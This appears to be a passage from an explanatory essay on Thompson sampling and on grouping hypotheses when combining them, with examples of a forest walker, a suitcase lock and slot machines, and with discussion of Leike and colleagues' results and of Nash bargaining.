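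*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) shows that with two options, Thompson sampling balances the expected loss in the next round against a measure of the remaining uncertainty. If we give the uncertainty any more or less weight, there are starting beliefs from which the learner settles on one option while the other might still be better. So the balance is delicate in the way Garrabrant suggests, but exploring "just enough" doesn't mean exploring as efficiently as possible. The paper also presents a different policy that reduced the total loss by more than 30 percent after 20 rounds. When two options look equally good on average, that policy tries the more uncertain one, while Thompson sampling doesn't favor it.

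All these guarantees concern the long run, and a learner may not survive that long. If the wolves are real, a walker who uses Thompson sampling takes the path one day in ten and has only a 35 percent chance of avoiding them for ten days. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent with such a guarantee has to explore every trap, in case it contains hidden treasure. Once the agent is caught, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as optimal. They could prove that its average loss per step falls to zero, but only for environments in which it can recover from mistakes. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that, under mild conditions, an agent with the strongest form of this guarantee eventually either causes each possible event, including its own destruction, or loses the ability to cause it.

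Thompson sampling also stops exploring too soon if the world keeps changing. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) recommends giving less weight to old observations, so that the learner never becomes certain. A walker who did this would occasionally try the path again, in case wolves had moved in.

### The suitcase lock

A commenter on Garrabrant's post found a case where Thompson sampling does badly without any wolves. A suitcase has a six-digit lock. On each turn, a player can pass, which is worth 9, or guess the combination, which is worth 10 if right and 1 if wrong. Each of the million combinations is a separate hypothesis, and under each the best action is to enter that combination, so Thompson sampling never passes.

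An average guess is worth 1.000009. If the player never repeats a guess, finding the combination takes about 500,000 turns and leaves the player about 4 million units worse off than passing. Finding it earns 1 extra unit per turn, so the player needs another 4 million turns to break even. In one version of the example, the player can also try a combination while passing, without losing anything, so accepting the loss from guessing brings no benefit.

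Leike and colleagues had described the same problem six years earlier. In their example, one slot machine always pays slightly less than 1. Among n others, one always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. Thompson sampling tries about half of the others before it finds the one that pays 1. If n is 100 and the safe machine pays 0.99, playing it for 100 rounds loses 1 unit compared with perfect play, while Thompson sampling loses about 50.

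Plurality has the same fault, so the commenter didn't blame the geometric mean. Both procedures select for the best action under each hypothesis, so they miss one that would be nearly as good under all of them. If we treat the combination as a chance event inside a single hypothesis, both procedures pass until the player knows it, so the million combinations belong in one cluster.

Garrabrant agreed that Thompson sampling changes "AIXI" in two ways. It replaces the rewards under each hypothesis with a vote for the best action, and it combines the hypotheses geometrically. The first change alone gives plurality, and the second alone gives something like Nash bargaining between the hypotheses. He saw no reason why the two changes must happen at the same level, and he defended making them together mainly by pointing to the long-run guarantees.

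Nash bargaining gives the right answer for the lock, which is to pass. If every hypothesis's zero point is a reward of 0, passing gives each of them 9. No mixture of guesses and passes has a higher average over the hypotheses, so none can have a higher geometric mean. But Garrabrant pointed out that bargaining depends on the zero points, as it does in the forest. If both zero points are at a reward of 0, the walker never takes the path and never learns. If the zero point of the hypothesis without wolves is at 5, the value of the road, the walker takes the path 10 percent of the time, as under Thompson sampling. Votes don't require choosing a zero point, because the chance of taking a hypothesis's best action has a natural zero.

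As a compromise, Leike and colleagues suggest adding one more hypothesis that predicts the average of all the others. Its probability never changes, because its predictions are neither better nor worse than the average. If it has a probability of 99 percent, the player with the suitcase passes 99 times out of 100 and guesses once. In effect, its probability sets how much of the decision to make inside one big cluster.

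*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* describes another safeguard, allowing only actions whose expected reward exceeds some minimum. With a minimum of 4, the player passes, but the walker stays on the road and never learns about the wolves. An action that fails the test can return later only if experience with similar actions raises its expected reward.

### Signs of a misplaced boundary

A cluster is probably too large if one of its members gets nothing in the only situation that matters to it, as with the wants for games in worlds 3, 4 and 5. This test requires knowing which situations matter to each member, because the work times alone could suggest that in world 1 the person neglects the want to save the world.

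Another warning is that a cluster's choice prevents anyone from finding out that it was wrong. The walker's average favours the road, and staying on it keeps the average unchanged. Similarly, if a family always puts one child's music lessons ahead of the other's, nobody will learn whether the other child had talent.

Clusters that are too small produce the opposite symptom: the rule passes over an option that would be better for every party. The commuter's expected reward from Thompson sampling is 6.1 under hypothesis 1, 5.1 under hypothesis 2 and 1.6 under hypothesis 3, while route B is worth 8 under all three. This cannot happen when we apply the geometric rule to rewards, because an option that is better for everyone has a higher product. It can happen when we replace rewards with votes for a favourite.

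We should also be suspicious of a result that changes when we relabel the parties, because whoever does the labelling can then decide the outcome. Plurality fails this test when hypotheses 2 and 3 merge. The household with its own studio passes it in a sense, since Cora loses because of something Ann and Ben can actually do. If they had only registered as a household, her share shouldn't have fallen.

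The forest and the lock need different boundaries, even though both involve a choice between a safe option and a risky one. One trip into the forest shows whether there are wolves and can gain the walker 5 a day from then on. One guess at the lock eliminates a millionth of the possibilities and has almost no chance of gaining the player even 1 unit a turn. Thompson sampling doesn't account for this difference, because it depends only on which action is best, not on how much better it is. Someone deciding whether to keep two hypotheses apart therefore has to consider what they would lose by testing the hypotheses, what they would gain from the answer, and whether they could recover from a bad result.
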